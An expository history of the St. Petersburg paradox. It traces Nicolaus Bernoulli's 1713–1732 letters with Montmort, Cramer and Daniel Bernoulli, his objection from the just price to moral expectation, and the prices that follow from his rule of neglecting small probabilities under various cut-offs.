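# Nicolaus Bernoulli's objection to moral expectation and his rule of neglecting small probabilities in the St. Petersburg game

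## The problem of 1713 and the first statement of the rule

The St. Petersburg game is a problem in probability theory about how to price a gamble. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player receives 1 coin if the first heads comes on toss 1, 2 coins if it comes on toss 2, 4 coins if it comes on toss 3, and in general 2^(n-1) coins if it comes on toss n. Mathematicians usually price a gamble by its expectation, the sum of each possible payout multiplied by its probability. The first payout adds 1/2 × 1 to that sum, the second 1/4 × 2, and the third 1/8 × 4. Each of the infinitely many possible payouts adds half a coin, so the expectation is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay even 20 coins to play.

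Nicolaus Bernoulli, a mathematician and lawyer from Basel, raised the problem in 1713 in a letter to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort. The best-known answers came later, from Gabriel Cramer of Geneva and from Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli. Both replaced the payouts with their worth to the recipient, which gives the moral expectation. Nicolaus accepted neither answer. He wanted the fair price, called the "equivalent" in the letters, which is the sum one player should in justice pay another for the chance. He proposed the neglect rule, which treats very small probabilities as zero when setting that price. Richard Pulskamp has translated the surviving passages in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013).

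Nicolaus's own game used a die. Cramer introduced the coin in 1728 to simplify the case. The name "St. Petersburg game" comes from the journal of the Petersburg Academy, where Daniel published his solution in 1738, and it has been in use since 1768, according to Csörgő's biographical article *Bernoulli, Nicolaus*.

### Nicolaus Bernoulli and the just price

Nicolaus I Bernoulli (1687–1759) was the son of a painter and alderman and the nephew of two leading mathematicians, Jakob and Johann Bernoulli. Many histories confuse him with his cousin Nicolaus (1695–1726), who was Johann's son and Daniel's brother. Nicolaus I studied mathematics under both uncles. He also trained as a lawyer because posts for mathematicians were scarce, as Beeley (2025) explains in *Promoting and Perfecting the ars conjectandi*. He later held the chair of mathematics at Padua and, at Basel, the chairs of logic and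 then law.

Bernoulli's legal training matters to how he understood expectation. Under the doctrine of the just price, each party to an exchange should receive as much as it gives. Kennefick (2025), in *Roman Law on the Just Price in Nicolaus Bernoulli's Mathematics*, finds the same idea at the root of probability theory. In their 1654 letters, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat asked how players should divide the stakes of an interrupted game. Christiaan Huygens, in the first printed textbook on probability (1657), asked at what price a player could fairly sell his place in a game.

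For example, two players each stake 32 coins on being the first to win three rounds, but they have to stop when the score is two to one. The leader would take all 64 coins if he won the next round, and if he lost, the score would be level and his share would be 32. The two outcomes are equally likely, so his expectation, which is also the fair price for his place in the game, is (64 + 32)/2 = 48 coins.

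Nicolaus carried this reasoning into contract law in his doctoral thesis of 1709, *De Usu conjectandi in jure*. Nearly all jurists exempted the sale of a chance, such as a fisherman's next catch or a life annuity, from the rule of the just price. One leading jurist justified the exemption for annuities on the ground that the length of any single life is entirely uncertain. Nicolaus replied that the exemption was no longer justified, because one can calculate what an uncertain thing is worth. One of his examples was an Italian contract under which a father paid a sum at his daughter's birth and received four or five times as much if she reached sixteen. Nicolaus calculated that the just multiple was 5.457. In the chapter on games, wagers and lotteries, he held a game lawful only if the risk of losing and the hope of gaining were in due proportion on both sides, so that a player with twice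 the skill should stake twice as much.

According to Csörgő, expectation was for Nicolaus the mathematical version of justice and equity. A case in which it gave an absurd price therefore cast doubt on this whole use of mathematics.

### Moral certainty

The other idea behind the neglect rule came from his uncle Jakob, who died in 1705, leaving *Ars Conjectandi* (*The Art of Conjecturing*) unfinished. Nicolaus had read the manuscript as a student, and he wrote the preface when the book came out in August 1713, a few weeks before he posed his problem.

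Jakob treated probability as a degree of certainty, with complete certainty equal to 1. In Oscar Sheynin's translation of the fourth part, *On the Law of Large Numbers* (2005), a thing is morally certain if its probability is so close to 1 that the difference is "insensible". It is morally impossible if its probability is only as large as the amount by which moral certainty falls short of 1. If 999/1000 is enough for moral certainty, something with a probability of 1/1000 is morally impossible.

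Jakob wrote that because complete certainty is rare, "necessity and use ordain" that people take the morally certain as absolutely certain (in Edith Sylla's translation, *The Art of Conjecturing*). He wanted magistrates to fix the minimum probability that counts as moral certainty, at 99/100 or 999/1000, so that judges would have a constant point of reference when giving verdicts.

A verdict is either yes or no, so a judge can use a limit of this kind to decide when he may stop doubting. A price depends on the size of the payout as well as its probability. A chance of 1/1000 is negligible for most verdicts, but a 1/1000 chance of winning a million coins adds 1,000 coins to an expectation. Jakob's rule just before this one was that our trust in a thing should shrink in proportion to its probability, which is how expectation treats a payout. Nicolaus was about to take the exception his uncle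 had made for judges and apply it to prices.

### The two die problems

Montmort was a wealthy amateur whose book on games of chance, *Essay d'analyse sur les jeux de hazard*, had appeared in 1708. Nicolaus spent two or three months at his château early in 1713 helping with a second edition, which also included their letters. On 9 September 1713 he sent Montmort five problems. In the fourth, A promises B 1 coin if B throws a six with an ordinary die on the first throw, 2 coins if the first six comes on the second throw, 3 if it comes on the third, and so on. What is B's expectation? The fifth problem repeats the question with the payouts changed to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, to the powers of three, to the squares (1, 4, 9, 16) or to the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64). Nicolaus added that most of this was not difficult, but that Montmort would find "something most curious".

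Montmort missed the difficulty. In November he answered that the last two problems were easy, because they only required summing series with squares, cubes and the like in the numerators and a geometric progression in the denominators, for which Jakob had given the method. He was right about the squares and cubes, where the expectations come to 66 and 1,086 coins, but not about the powers of two and three.

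### The calculation of 20 February 1714

Nicolaus wrote back that Montmort would have done well to work the problems out, and did it for him. Call B's expectation in the fourth problem x. On the first throw one face of the die brings him 1 coin, and the other five leave him still waiting for a six. Call the value of that waiting position y. Then

x = (1 + 5y)/6.

A player who has missed once faces possible payouts of 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, each a coin more than the 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on he faced at the start. So y = x + 1, the equation becomes x = (5x + 6)/6, and x = 6. Summing the infinite series gives the same answer.

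With the payouts 1, 2, 4, 8 only one thing changes. A player who has missed once now faces 2, 4, 8, 16, which is double the original prospect, so y = 2x. This gives

x = (1 + 10x)/6, and therefore x = −1/4.

B can never lose anything by holding this chance, so it cannot be worth less than nothing. The series shows what has gone wrong. The first six comes on throw n with probability (1/6)(5/6)^(n-1) and then pays 2^(n-1) coins, so throw n adds (1/6)(5/3)^(n-1) to the expectation. The terms are 1/6, 5/18, 25/54 and so on, each larger than the one before. The first n of them add up to

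(1/4)(5/3)^n − 1/4,

which is about 41 coins after ten throws and about 6,838 after twenty. The sum grows without limit. The −1/4 is the constant left over when one ignores the part that grows. Solving the equation for x means subtracting 10x from both sides, which is legitimate only if x is a finite number, and here no finite value exists. Cramer's coin would have exposed the fault at once, because the same steps then lead to x = x + 1/2, which has no finite solution at all.

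Nicolaus cautiously suggested another reading, in which −1/4 is 1 divided by −4. A fraction grows as its denominator shrinks, and becomes infinite when the denominator reaches zero. A denominator below zero would then make the fraction greater than 1/0, and B's expectation would be "more than infinity". A mathematician today would say that the series diverges. The rest of Nicolaus's letter does not depend on whether the expectation is infinite or more than infinite, because an infinite expectation is enough to create the problem.

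### From an infinite price to the neglect rule

Nicolaus Bernoulli then argued as follows:

1. If the fair price equals the expectation, B must pay A an infinite sum for the chance.
2. It is morally impossible that B should fail to throw a six in a finite number of throws, and every finite number of throws brings a finite payout.
3. So B, having paid an infinite sum, would always lose.
4. The fair price is therefore not always the expectation, which goes against "our fundamental rule".
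5. The reason is that "the cases which have a very small probability must be neglected", even though they can add a great deal to the expectation.

The first four steps are sound, because an infinite price cannot be fair if it guarantees a loss to the person who pays it. The fifth does not follow from them. The probability that B never throws a six is zero, not just very small, because (5/6)^n falls towards zero as the number of throws n increases. To show that an infinite price is absurd, Nicolaus had to disregard only that case, whereas the neglect rule also disregards cases with small but positive probabilities.

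At any finite price, however high, B no longer faces a certain loss. Suppose he pays 1,000 coins. In the coin version he comes out ahead if the first ten tosses all land tails, which has probability 1/1024, since heads on the eleventh pays 1,024. This may still be a poor bargain, but showing that 1,000 coins is too much requires a further argument. The judgment of sensible people, to which Cramer and Nicolaus both appealed in 1728, might be enough, but it does not explain why the price is too high. The reason may be the small probabilities of the large prizes, or it may be the declining value of money, which Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli chose.

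The difficulty is greater with the die. B fails to throw a six in ten throws with a probability of about 0.16, so at a price of 1,000 coins he has roughly one chance in six of a profit, which is too likely to call morally impossible. Jakob's limits don't bring the price down to anything a person would pay either. A game of more than 38 throws has a probability just under 1/1000, and if B treats that probability as zero, the remaining cases still have an expectation of about 67 million coins. With the looser limit of 99/100, he can ignore everything after the 26th throw, and the price is still about 147,000 coins. In 1714 Nicolaus named no cut-off (a probability at or below which a case counts as zero) and did not work out a price.

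He saw that the rule must also apply to finite expectations, so he suspected that the 6 coins of the fourth problem might be too much. The effect there is slight, since leaving out games of more than 38 throws lowers the figure from 6 to about 5.96. The rule matters more for large lotteries. He wrote that when a lottery has one or two very large prizes and a very large number of tickets, the just value of a ticket is less than the lottery's money divided by the number of tickets.

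Three years earlier he had worked on a large lottery without any such reservation. In a letter of 26 February 1711, printed in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli with Montmort* (2009), he examined the Lottery of Lorraine, whose organiser promised 25 livres back to anyone who bought 50 tickets and won nothing. With 20,000 prizes among a million tickets, such a buyer has a probability of about 0.37 of winning nothing. Nicolaus multiplied this by the 500,000 livres of possible refunds and put the cost of the promise at about 184,000 livres, against the 75,000 that the organiser kept. He remarked that it was no wonder if a man who ran such a lottery went bankrupt. The neglect rule would not change this calculation, since 0.37 is not a small probability, but it would change the price of a ticket whose value lies mostly in one large prize. The argument about a certain loss does not support the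 rule in that case, because no infinite sum is involved and some ticket has to win.

### Montmort's unfinished reply

Montmort answered on 24 March 1714. He agreed that the fourth problem comes to 6. He thought the remark about the fraction "well found", but he could not believe that B's advantage in the fifth problem was infinite, let alone more than infinite. He was also unwilling to give up the expectation rule, which he thought "must be generally true", yet he pointed to no error in the calculation that leads from the rule to the result he rejected. He agreed that the whole question deserved study and said that nobody was better able to study it than Nicolaus.

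A year later he reported that he had enough notes on the two problems to fill at least sixteen pages, but lacked the strength to write them up. Bellhouse and Fillion (2015), in *Le Her and Other Problems in Probability*, count forty-two further letters between the two men after 1713, at first about a long dispute over a card game and then, from about 1715, mostly about infinite series. In March 1716 Nicolaus asked again for Montmort's thoughts on the last two problems and reminded him of his promise to leave nothing out. Montmort replied that December that he owed Nicolaus a response on all five, but needed time, being "absent-minded and lazy". The surviving passages on the game contain no later answer from him, and he died of smallpox in 1719.

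## Why moral expectation does not settle the fair price

Gabriel Cramer wrote to Nicolaus Bernoulli from London on 21 May 1728 that he believed he had solved the fifth problem. He argued that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while people of good sense value it by the use they can make of it. The expectation is infinite only because of the enormous sums paid if the first heads comes very late, such as on the 100th or the 1,000th toss. Cramer wrote that such a sum would please him no more than 10 or 20 million coins, and would make him no more willing to play.

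### Cramer's two solutions

To get a price from this idea, Cramer supposed that any sum above 2^24 coins (16,777,216) is worth the same to him as 2^24. Each of the first 24 tosses still adds half a coin to the moral expectation, which makes 12. From the 25th toss on, the payout counts as 2^24 while its probability keeps halving, so the later tosses add 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which sums to 1 coin and brings the moral expectation to 13 coins.

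Cramer admitted that this was not quite right, since 100 million coins do give more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times as much. In a postscript he tried another supposition, that the value of money grows as its square root, so that 40 million coins please him twice as much as 10 million. The pleasure he can expect from the game is then

(1/2)√1 + (1/4)√2 + (1/8)√4 + (1/16)√8 + …

Each term is the one before it divided by √2, and the terms add up to 1 + √2/2, or about 1.71. This total is an amount of pleasure, and the price is the amount of money whose loss would hurt just as much. The square root of the price is therefore 1.71, so the price is about 2.9 coins. Cramer thought this was closer than 13 to what people would commonly pay, although he doubted anyone could find a really reasonable supposition of this kind.

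Both prices depend on using a coin. With Nicolaus's die the game lasts longer, and the ceiling of 2^24 coins gives a price of about 263,800. With the square root, each term of the sum is 5√2/6, or about 1.18, times the one before, so the moral expectation is infinite. It is also infinite with the coin if the payouts are 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, because their square roots are the payouts of the original coin game. Cramer's square root therefore gives a finite price for the original coin game but not for others very like it, including the die game Nicolaus had posed.

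### Why people refuse to pay 20 coins

Nicolaus did not notice this, and his answer of 3 July 1728 made a different argument. He granted that Cramer had shown why nobody should pay an infinite sum, but he said Cramer had not found the true reason for the gap between the expectation and the common estimate. In his view, nobody of good sense would pay 20 coins, because at that price a player has a very small chance of gaining anything and believes he is morally certain to lose. This holds whether or not an infinite sum gives much more pleasure than 100 million. The player comes out ahead only if the first five tosses all land tails, which has a probability of 1/32. Nicolaus wrote that ordinary people do not consider millions here, or even hundreds of coins.

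Cramer's own figures support this. If people refused only because vast sums are useless to them, they would gladly pay 12 coins for a game worth 13. Yet a player who pays 12 loses money 15 times out of 16, and Cramer himself thought 13 too high to match the common estimate. Valuing money by its square root comes closer to that estimate because it reduces the value of small payouts as well as large ones. But it assumes that 4 coins give only twice the pleasure of 1, which is hard to believe of anyone who already has money. Nicolaus later pointed out that Cramer had ignored what a player already owns.

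Cramer replied from Leiden in September that he had never claimed to guess what moves other people and had only looked for a reason "to persuade myself that I must not give an infinite equivalent". He thought a sensible man ought to take even a very small chance into account, although most people do not. He added that he could at least ask himself how much wealth would satisfy him, but could never say at what point a probability becomes zero.

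This answers the objection about motives well, because a reason can be sound even if few people act on it. It also narrows what Cramer had established to how much he should be willing to pay, given his own feelings about money. A seller who accepted that sum would not necessarily be receiving what the chance was worth.

### What the other player can pay

In October 1728 Nicolaus sent the coin version of the game to Daniel in St. Petersburg, mentioning that Cramer had sent him a solution that did not entirely satisfy him. Daniel wrote in November that the problem was easy, and that its slight paradox lay in the small probability of a game lasting more than 20 or 30 throws. Nicolaus had also looked to small probabilities for an answer in 1714. He replied to Daniel that this was a real difficulty as well as a paradox, and asked whether it was right to give an infinite sum for the chance, which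 he believed it was not.

Daniel next considered how rich the other player is. He sent the idea to his father Johann in a letter of late 1729 that is now lost, but Nicolaus's reply shows what it was. If A, who promises the payouts, owns only 2^24 coins, he cannot pay B more than that however late the first heads comes. The calculation is then the one that gave Cramer 13 coins, except that the limit is on what A can pay instead of on the pleasure B gets from money. In general, if A owns 2^k coins, B's expectation is k/2 + 1. If A owns about a million coins, B's chance is worth 11, and A would need about 275 billion to make it worth 20.

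On this account, the fair price is still the expectation, and people are right to refuse to pay 20 coins. This requires no assumption about the pleasure of money. Nicolaus nevertheless rejected this account on 4 February 1730, asking what A must pay B now to be released from the game if he has already committed to playing it once.

In this version of the problem, B already has the chance and A cannot back out, so the only question is how much A owes, not whether to play. Nicolaus did not explain why this rules out the appeal to A's means. He may have thought that poverty does not reduce a debt, since a man with 100 coins who owes 1,000 still owes 1,000. But the creditor's claim is worth only what he can collect. If A owns a million coins and pays 11 for his release, B receives the full expectation of anything A could have paid him. Daniel's suggestion was therefore better for real players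 than Nicolaus allowed, but it gives no answer for the game as Nicolaus posed it, in which A pays whatever falls due.

In January 1731, Daniel repeated that the problem was too vague unless one knew how much the other player could pay. By July he had a new solution, based on the wealth of the player who receives the payouts.

### Daniel Bernoulli's rule

Daniel sent Nicolaus a draft and published the final version in 1738 as *Specimen theoriae novae de mensura sortis*. Louise Sommer translated it into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). Daniel's main assumption is that the benefit a person gets from a small gain is proportional to the gain and inversely proportional to what he already owns. If one man owns 100,000 ducats and another owns 100,000 half-ducats, a gain of one ducat is worth twice as much to the poorer man. Daniel counted earning power as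 part of a person's fortune, so even a beggar owns something.

In symbols, when a fortune x grows by a tiny amount dx, the benefit is b·dx/x, where b is a constant. Adding up these small benefits as the fortune rises from w to w + g gives b·log((w + g)/w). To value a chance, Daniel averaged the benefits of the possible gains according to their probabilities and asked what certain gain, V, would bring the same benefit. An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so for the St. Petersburg game the rule becomes

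V = (w + 1)^(1/2) × (w + 2)^(1/4) × (w + 4)^(1/8) × (w + 8)^(1/16) × … − w.

For a player who owns nothing, w = 0, and every factor is a power of 2. The product is 2 raised to the power

1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + 4/32 + …

This exponent is the average number of tails before the first heads, which is 1, so the chance is worth 2^1 = 2 ducats. With Nicolaus's die, the average number of misses before the first six is 5, so the same player would value the chance at 2^5 = 32 ducats. Unlike Cramer's square root, the logarithm gives the die problem a finite price.

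Daniel calculated that the chance is worth about 3 ducats to a player who owns 10, about 4 to one who owns 100, and about 6 to one who owns 1,000. For large fortunes each doubling adds roughly half a ducat, so only someone with nearly 300 billion ducats could sensibly pay 20. These values assume the player gets the chance for free. A buyer pays before he plays, so the most he should pay is slightly different. Daniel gave a separate equation for this case and noted that the difference is very small when the fortune is large.

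### The objection from justice

Nicolaus replied on 5 April 1732 that he had read the draft with pleasure and found the theory "most ingenious", but that it did not solve the problem. In his view, the problem was to find how much one player must in justice or equity give another for the advantage he receives, so that the game is fair, not to measure the pleasure of winning or the sorrow of losing.

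The two questions are far apart, because Daniel's rule makes the value of a game depend on the player's wealth. If A offers the same game to two people, one with 10 ducats and the other with 1,000, the rule values it at 3 ducats for the poorer and 6 for the richer, although A promises both of them the same thing. But by the sixteenth century, as Kennefick explains, most lawyers identified the just price with the market price, and it could not vary with the social status of the parties.

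Daniel's example of a lottery ticket raises the same difficulty. A very poor man holds a ticket that pays either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. Daniel thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. Suppose the poor man owns 100 ducats and the rich man 100,000. By Daniel's rule, the seller gains at any price above about 1,318 ducats, and the buyer gains at any price below about 9,501. Any price between these benefits both men, so the rule does not determine a single price.

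Under Roman law, if someone sold land for less than half its just price, the buyer had to make up the difference or return the land. Nicolaus applied the idea of a just price to chances as well. Since a probability of one half is not small, he would have put the just price of this ticket at its expectation, 10,000 ducats. If the rich man bought it for 1,400, both men would be better off by Daniel's measure, but the seller would have received only about a seventh of its just price.

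Daniel's rule also does not answer Nicolaus's counter-question of 1730, which asked how much A owes B for release from the game. B, who has 100 ducats, would lose nothing by releasing A for about 4.4 ducats. A, however, always faces some chance of a payout large enough to take everything he has. If that includes his earning power, the logarithm of his remaining fortune is minus infinity, and by Daniel's rule he should give up any part of his fortune short of the whole to escape the risk. Both would therefore accept any sum from about 4.4 ducats to almost all that A owns.

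The objection is strongest for a game that everyone agrees is fair. Two players have 100 ducats each, and each stakes 50 on a coin toss. Each then has an equal chance of ending with 50 or 150 ducats, which by Daniel's rule is worth √(50 × 150), or just under 87 ducats. By that rule, the bet leaves both players more than 13 ducats worse off, while a player who starts with 200 ducats and stakes 50 is only about 6 worse off. Daniel concluded that nature is warning us to avoid dice altogether.

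Nicolaus objected to Daniel that people call a game fair when both players stake the same sum under the same conditions, even though neither player's pleasure in winning would equal his sorrow at losing. Daniel himself used "fair" in both senses. In his theory he required that the harm of losing a fair game equal the benefit of winning it, yet he also called the even bet perfectly fair while showing that it harms both players. By his formula, a player with 100 ducats should risk no more than 33⅓ to win 50 on a coin toss. Two such players cannot both have those terms, since what one wins the other loses. If fairness required them, no coin bet between the two could be fair.

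This does not refute Daniel's rule as advice, since a bet can be just and still be foolish for both players. The rule may also help explain the market price, because what buyers will pay depends partly on their wealth. But a judge who used it to divide money between two players would first have to decide whose wealth to count, and the rule does not specify this.

### The bankruptcy of Muller

When Daniel sent his draft, he remarked that members of the Bernoulli family who had lost everything in the bankruptcy of a Mr. Muller might have been spared if they had followed his principle, meaning that they should have spread their money. In the published paper he illustrated this with a merchant who owns 4,000 ducats at home and has 8,000 ducats' worth of goods to bring in by sea, where one ship in ten sinks. By his rule the goods are worth 6,751 ducats to the merchant if he ships them all in one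 ship and 7,033 if he divides them between two. The value never rises above 7,200 ducats, which is the expectation however many ships he uses.

Nicolaus thought Daniel could have spared the remark. A loan of 1,000 coins to a dealer who has one chance in ten of going bankrupt is worth 900, he wrote, and two loans of 500 to two such dealers are also worth 900. For a lender with another 1,000 coins at home, and with independent risks, Daniel's rule gives different figures:

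- one loan: 2000^(9/10) × 1000^(1/10) − 1000, or about 866 coins
- two loans: 2000^(81/100) × 1500^(18/100) × 1000^(1/100) − 1000, or about 886 coins

Nicolaus argued that Daniel had shown only that a single large loan carries the risk of greater sorrow, not of greater loss. He agreed that a lender does better to divide his money, but thought everyone knew that without the theory, since people in Basel already said that one should not put too many eggs in one basket. A lender who divides 1,000 coins between two debtors loses them all with probability 1/100 instead of 1/10. Nicolaus also asked what a man should do if he needs to invest his money but finds no opportunity to lend it in small parts.

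Daniel had the better argument about the lender's choice. Dividing the money between two debtors makes a total loss less likely, but it raises the probability of losing something from 10 to 19 percent. The average loss is 100 coins either way. So a lender who prefers two debtors must regard losing 1,000 coins as more than twice as bad as losing 500, as Daniel's theory asserts. Nicolaus accepted the advice to divide the money but dismissed the assumption behind it. His figure of 900 coins is what someone should pay to take over the loans, which is a separate question from how the lender should divide the money. The price is the same for both arrangements, and the original lender's distress at a loss does not affect it.

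### Daniel's reply in print

Daniel reported the objection at the end of his 1738 paper. According to him, Nicolaus had no complaint about the theory when each person values his own prospects, but thought the case was different when a third person, acting as a judge, has to value the players' prospects according to equity and justice. Daniel added only that he had discussed this in section 2.

This is milder than what Nicolaus had written. In the published passage of his letter, he says that the just price is the problem itself, not a further case that the theory leaves out, and he does not mention a judge. Daniel still claimed in the printed paper that his rule solved the St. Petersburg problem.

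In section 2 Daniel explained the reasoning behind the ordinary rule of expectation. If two people face identical risks, neither has reason to expect more than the other, so only the terms of the risk should count, not their personal circumstances. He wrote that the highest judges might well decide this way, but that the present task called for deliberation rather than judgment. The task was to give rules by which each person could value a risk according to his own fortune. In a note to the French translation, Bernoulli's *Esquisse d'une théorie nouvelle de mesure du sort* (1985), Bernard Bru suggests that Daniel probably wrote the remark about judges in response to Nicolaus's letter. Teira, in *A note on the normative dimension of the St. Petersburg paradox*, also takes it as directed at Nicolaus, and connects it with an older distinction between judgment, which belongs to law, and deliberation,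 which belongs to prudence.

Daniel conceded in his reply that his rule is not a rule for judges and so does not give the fair price, but he did not concede that Nicolaus's question was the more important one. He also did not say what a judge should do with the St. Petersburg game. If judges ignore the players' fortunes and follow the ordinary rule, they must order B to pay an infinite sum, which is the absurdity that started the discussion. In section 3 Daniel argued that the ordinary rule must be discarded because the poor man and the rich man cannot value the lottery ticket alike. But that argument is about what each of them should do, which he had separated in section 2 from what a judge should decide.

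Daniel then printed most of Cramer's letter, which Nicolaus had copied out for him, and marvelled at how closely it agreed with his own theory. He corrected only the price, which he thought should be 12 ducats instead of 13. If sums above 2^24 ducats add nothing, he argued, a player need not consider anything after the 24th toss. But Cramer's figure was right, because the thirteenth ducat is the value of a 1 in 2^24 chance of getting past the 24th toss and receiving 2^24 ducats. Daniel's correction treated this probability, about one in 17 million, as zero. Nicolaus had proposed neglecting small probabilities in the same letter of 1732, and had used this rule to calculate a price of 2½ coins, but Daniel left this out of his report.

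## How the neglect rule sets a price, and the difficulty of the cut-off

Nicolaus Bernoulli first worked out a price from the neglect rule in his letter to Cramer of 3 July 1728. He wrote that to set the price justly, one must determine how small a probability has to be before it counts as nothing. He thought nobody could determine this exactly, so he started from a sensible man who refuses to pay 20 coins for the game and asked which probabilities that man must be ignoring.

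### Two calculations from one refusal

Nicolaus supposed that the man refuses because he is sure of winning less than 20 coins. No payout lies between 16 and 32, so if he thinks it impossible to win 20 or more, he must think it impossible to win 32 or more. The price then follows in four steps:

1. The probability of winning 32 coins or more is 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + …, which sums to 1/32.
2. The man treats this probability as zero, so he treats every probability of 1/32 or less as zero.
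3. A win of exactly 16 coins also has a probability of 1/32, so he ignores that too.
4. What remains is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + 1/16 × 8 = 2 coins.

The mistake is in step 3. The 1/32 in step 1 is the probability of winning 32 coins or more, but Nicolaus applied it to a single win. The probability of winning 16 coins or more is 1/16, which is above the limit. The result also contradicts the starting point, since a man who is sure of winning less than 20 coins has no reason to rule out 16.

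Nicolaus then offered another calculation, adding that he did not know whether it was more just. Here the man counts every win below 20 coins as possible and every larger win as impossible. The most probable win he ignores is 32 coins, at 1/64, so he treats only probabilities below 1/32 as zero. The 16-coin win still counts and adds half a coin, which makes the price 2½. Pulskamp's English translation of the 1728 letter also gives a total of 2 here, with the 16 coins multiplied by zero. This looks like a slip, because the wording implies 2½, which is the total in the 1732 letter where Nicolaus repeated the argument to Daniel.

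In 1732 Nicolaus admitted that this reasoning was not very exact. He believed that combining it with Cramer's and Daniel's ideas would give the exact price, but the surviving letters do not show how. If a player values money by Cramer's square root and ignores every win above 16 coins, the price is just under 2 coins. With the same cut-off, Daniel's logarithm and a fortune of 100 coins, it is about 2.46 coins. A combined price would therefore again depend on the player's fortune or feelings about money.

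### The price depends only on the cut-off

Each toss adds half a coin to the expectation, so a player who counts only the first n tosses sets a price of n/2 coins. The probability of winning on toss n is 1/2^n, and the player counts that toss if this probability is above the cut-off. Halving the cut-off adds one more toss and raises the price by half a coin.

A game that really stops after n tosses is worth one coin more if it pays 2^n coins when the deciding side never comes up than if it pays nothing. In *Mémoire sur le calcul des probabilités*, which he read to the Paris Academy of Sciences in 1784, the French mathematician Condorcet valued the game with this payment at n/2 + 1 coins, the same as a game against someone who owns only 2^n coins.

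The neglect rule can give the better of two games a lower value. Suppose the game stops after five tosses and pays 32 coins if all five land tails. The wins of 16 and 32 coins then each have a probability of 1/32, and a player who ignores only smaller probabilities values the game at 3½ coins. By the same rule, he values the full game at 2½, even though it never pays less than the shortened one and pays more whenever the first six tosses land tails. This happens because splitting one prize into several less probable ones, each at least as large, can push them all below the cut-off. The economist Tibor Neugebauer (2010) makes a similar point in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, where he finds it odd that Nicolaus's sum leaves out everything above 16 coins.

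With Nicolaus's original die, the price depends heavily on whether a player applies the cut-off to single wins or to whole ranges of wins, though with the coin the choice makes little difference. If the cut-off is 1/32 and the player applies it to single wins, he counts the first 10 throws of the die and the price is about 41 coins. If he ignores only a range whose total probability is 1/32 or less, he counts the first 20 throws and the price is about 6,838 coins.

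### Cut-offs from the risk of death

Later writers tried to base the cut-off on something outside the game. The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon heard of the problem from Cramer in Geneva in 1730 and published his own treatment in 1777. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) translates it into English. Buffon argued that people fear death more than anything else, so a risk of death that does not trouble a reasonable person is small enough to ignore. His mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next 24 hours. Since a healthy man of that age does not worry about dying that day, Buffon concluded that any probability of 1/10,000 or less should count as zero.

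In the St. Petersburg game, this cut-off keeps the 13th toss, at 1/8,192, and excludes the 14th, at 1/16,384, so the price is 6½ coins. Buffon got 5. He argued that other hopes and fears are weaker than the fear of death, so even a probability of 1/1,000 is almost zero for them, and he stopped at the tenth toss. But the tenth toss has a probability of 1/1,024, so by his own limit he should have excluded it too, for a price of 4½. Five was also roughly the average payout he had found by having a child play the game 2,048 times.

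Buffon sent his idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who replied in 1762 that he strongly approved of it. By then, Daniel was openly willing to ignore small probabilities, but he preferred a limit of 1/100,000. He pointed out that the mortality tables include people who are already ill and do fear death, so the risk that a healthy man ignores is smaller than the tables suggest. Buffon conceded that the limit might be slightly below 1/10,000, but not ten times smaller.

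Neither of them explained why the period should be a day. The same man's risk of dying within a week is about 1/1,456, which would give a price of 5 coins. His risk of dying within an hour is about 1/245,000, which would give 8½. If he is not afraid of dying within any of these periods, Buffon's argument supports all three prices equally.

Condorcet also took a number from mortality tables, but for criminal trials. Daston (2007), in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, explains that he wanted to know what risk of a false conviction a just society could accept. He would have preferred to use a danger that people accept without a second thought, such as crossing from Dover to Calais in calm weather on a sound ship, but he had no statistics for the crossing. He instead took the difference between the risks of dying within a week at two neighbouring ages, such as 39 and 40, which gave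 him 1/144,768. He insisted that the standard be a risk people take voluntarily and knowingly, not one they ignore because it is "habitual and inevitable", which rules out Buffon's daily risk of death.

Condorcet did not propose this number for the St. Petersburg game, and according to Neugebauer he objected to treating small probabilities as zero. Using it as a cut-off would keep the 17th toss, which has a probability of 1/131,072, and give a price of 8½ coins. The table compares it with other limits, including one that the French mathematician Émile Borel proposed in the twentieth century for events that are impossible on the scale of the universe.

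| Cut-off | Who proposed it | Last toss counted | Price in coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | Nicolaus Bernoulli, 1728 | 4 | 2 |
| just below 1/32 | Nicolaus Bernoulli, 1728 and 1732 | 5 | 2½ |
| 1/1,000 | Jakob Bernoulli, for verdicts | 9 | 4½ |
| 1/10,000 | Buffon | 13 | 6½ |
| 1/100,000 | Daniel Bernoulli, 1762 | 16 | 8 |
| 1/144,768 | Condorcet, for verdicts | 17 | 8½ |
| 1/10^50 | Borel | 166 | 83 |

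The prices rise slowly, so a rough cut-off is enough to show that the game is worth a few coins, not thousands. But the cut-offs with some independent support give prices at which the player usually loses, a problem Nicolaus had raised against Cramer. A player who pays 8½ coins loses money 15 times out of 16, and one who pays 6½ loses 7 times out of 8. Condorcet made the same complaint about games with a fixed number of tosses. If the limit is 14 tosses, the fair stake is 8 coins, and he thought both players would nearly always do better to refuse such terms. A price of 2½ is easier to accept, but it requires neglecting a 1 in 32 chance, and a judge who followed Jakob or Condorcet would not convict with that chance of error.

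### Where a probability becomes zero

Nicolaus himself wrote that the limits of small probabilities "are not precise", and that one should not be quicker to count a probability of 1/100 as nothing than a probability of 1/99. A fixed cut-off of 1/100 treats the two differently. If the prize is a million coins, a 1/99 chance of winning it is worth about 10,101 coins, and a 1/100 chance is worth nothing.

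Cramer thought his own method had an advantage on this point, because he could consult his own wants but could never fix where a probability becomes zero. His ceiling of 10 or 20 million coins was also imprecise, and in both methods doubling or halving the limit changes the price by about half a coin. But Cramer could use his wants to decide what he himself should pay, while Nicolaus needed a limit that would bind both players.

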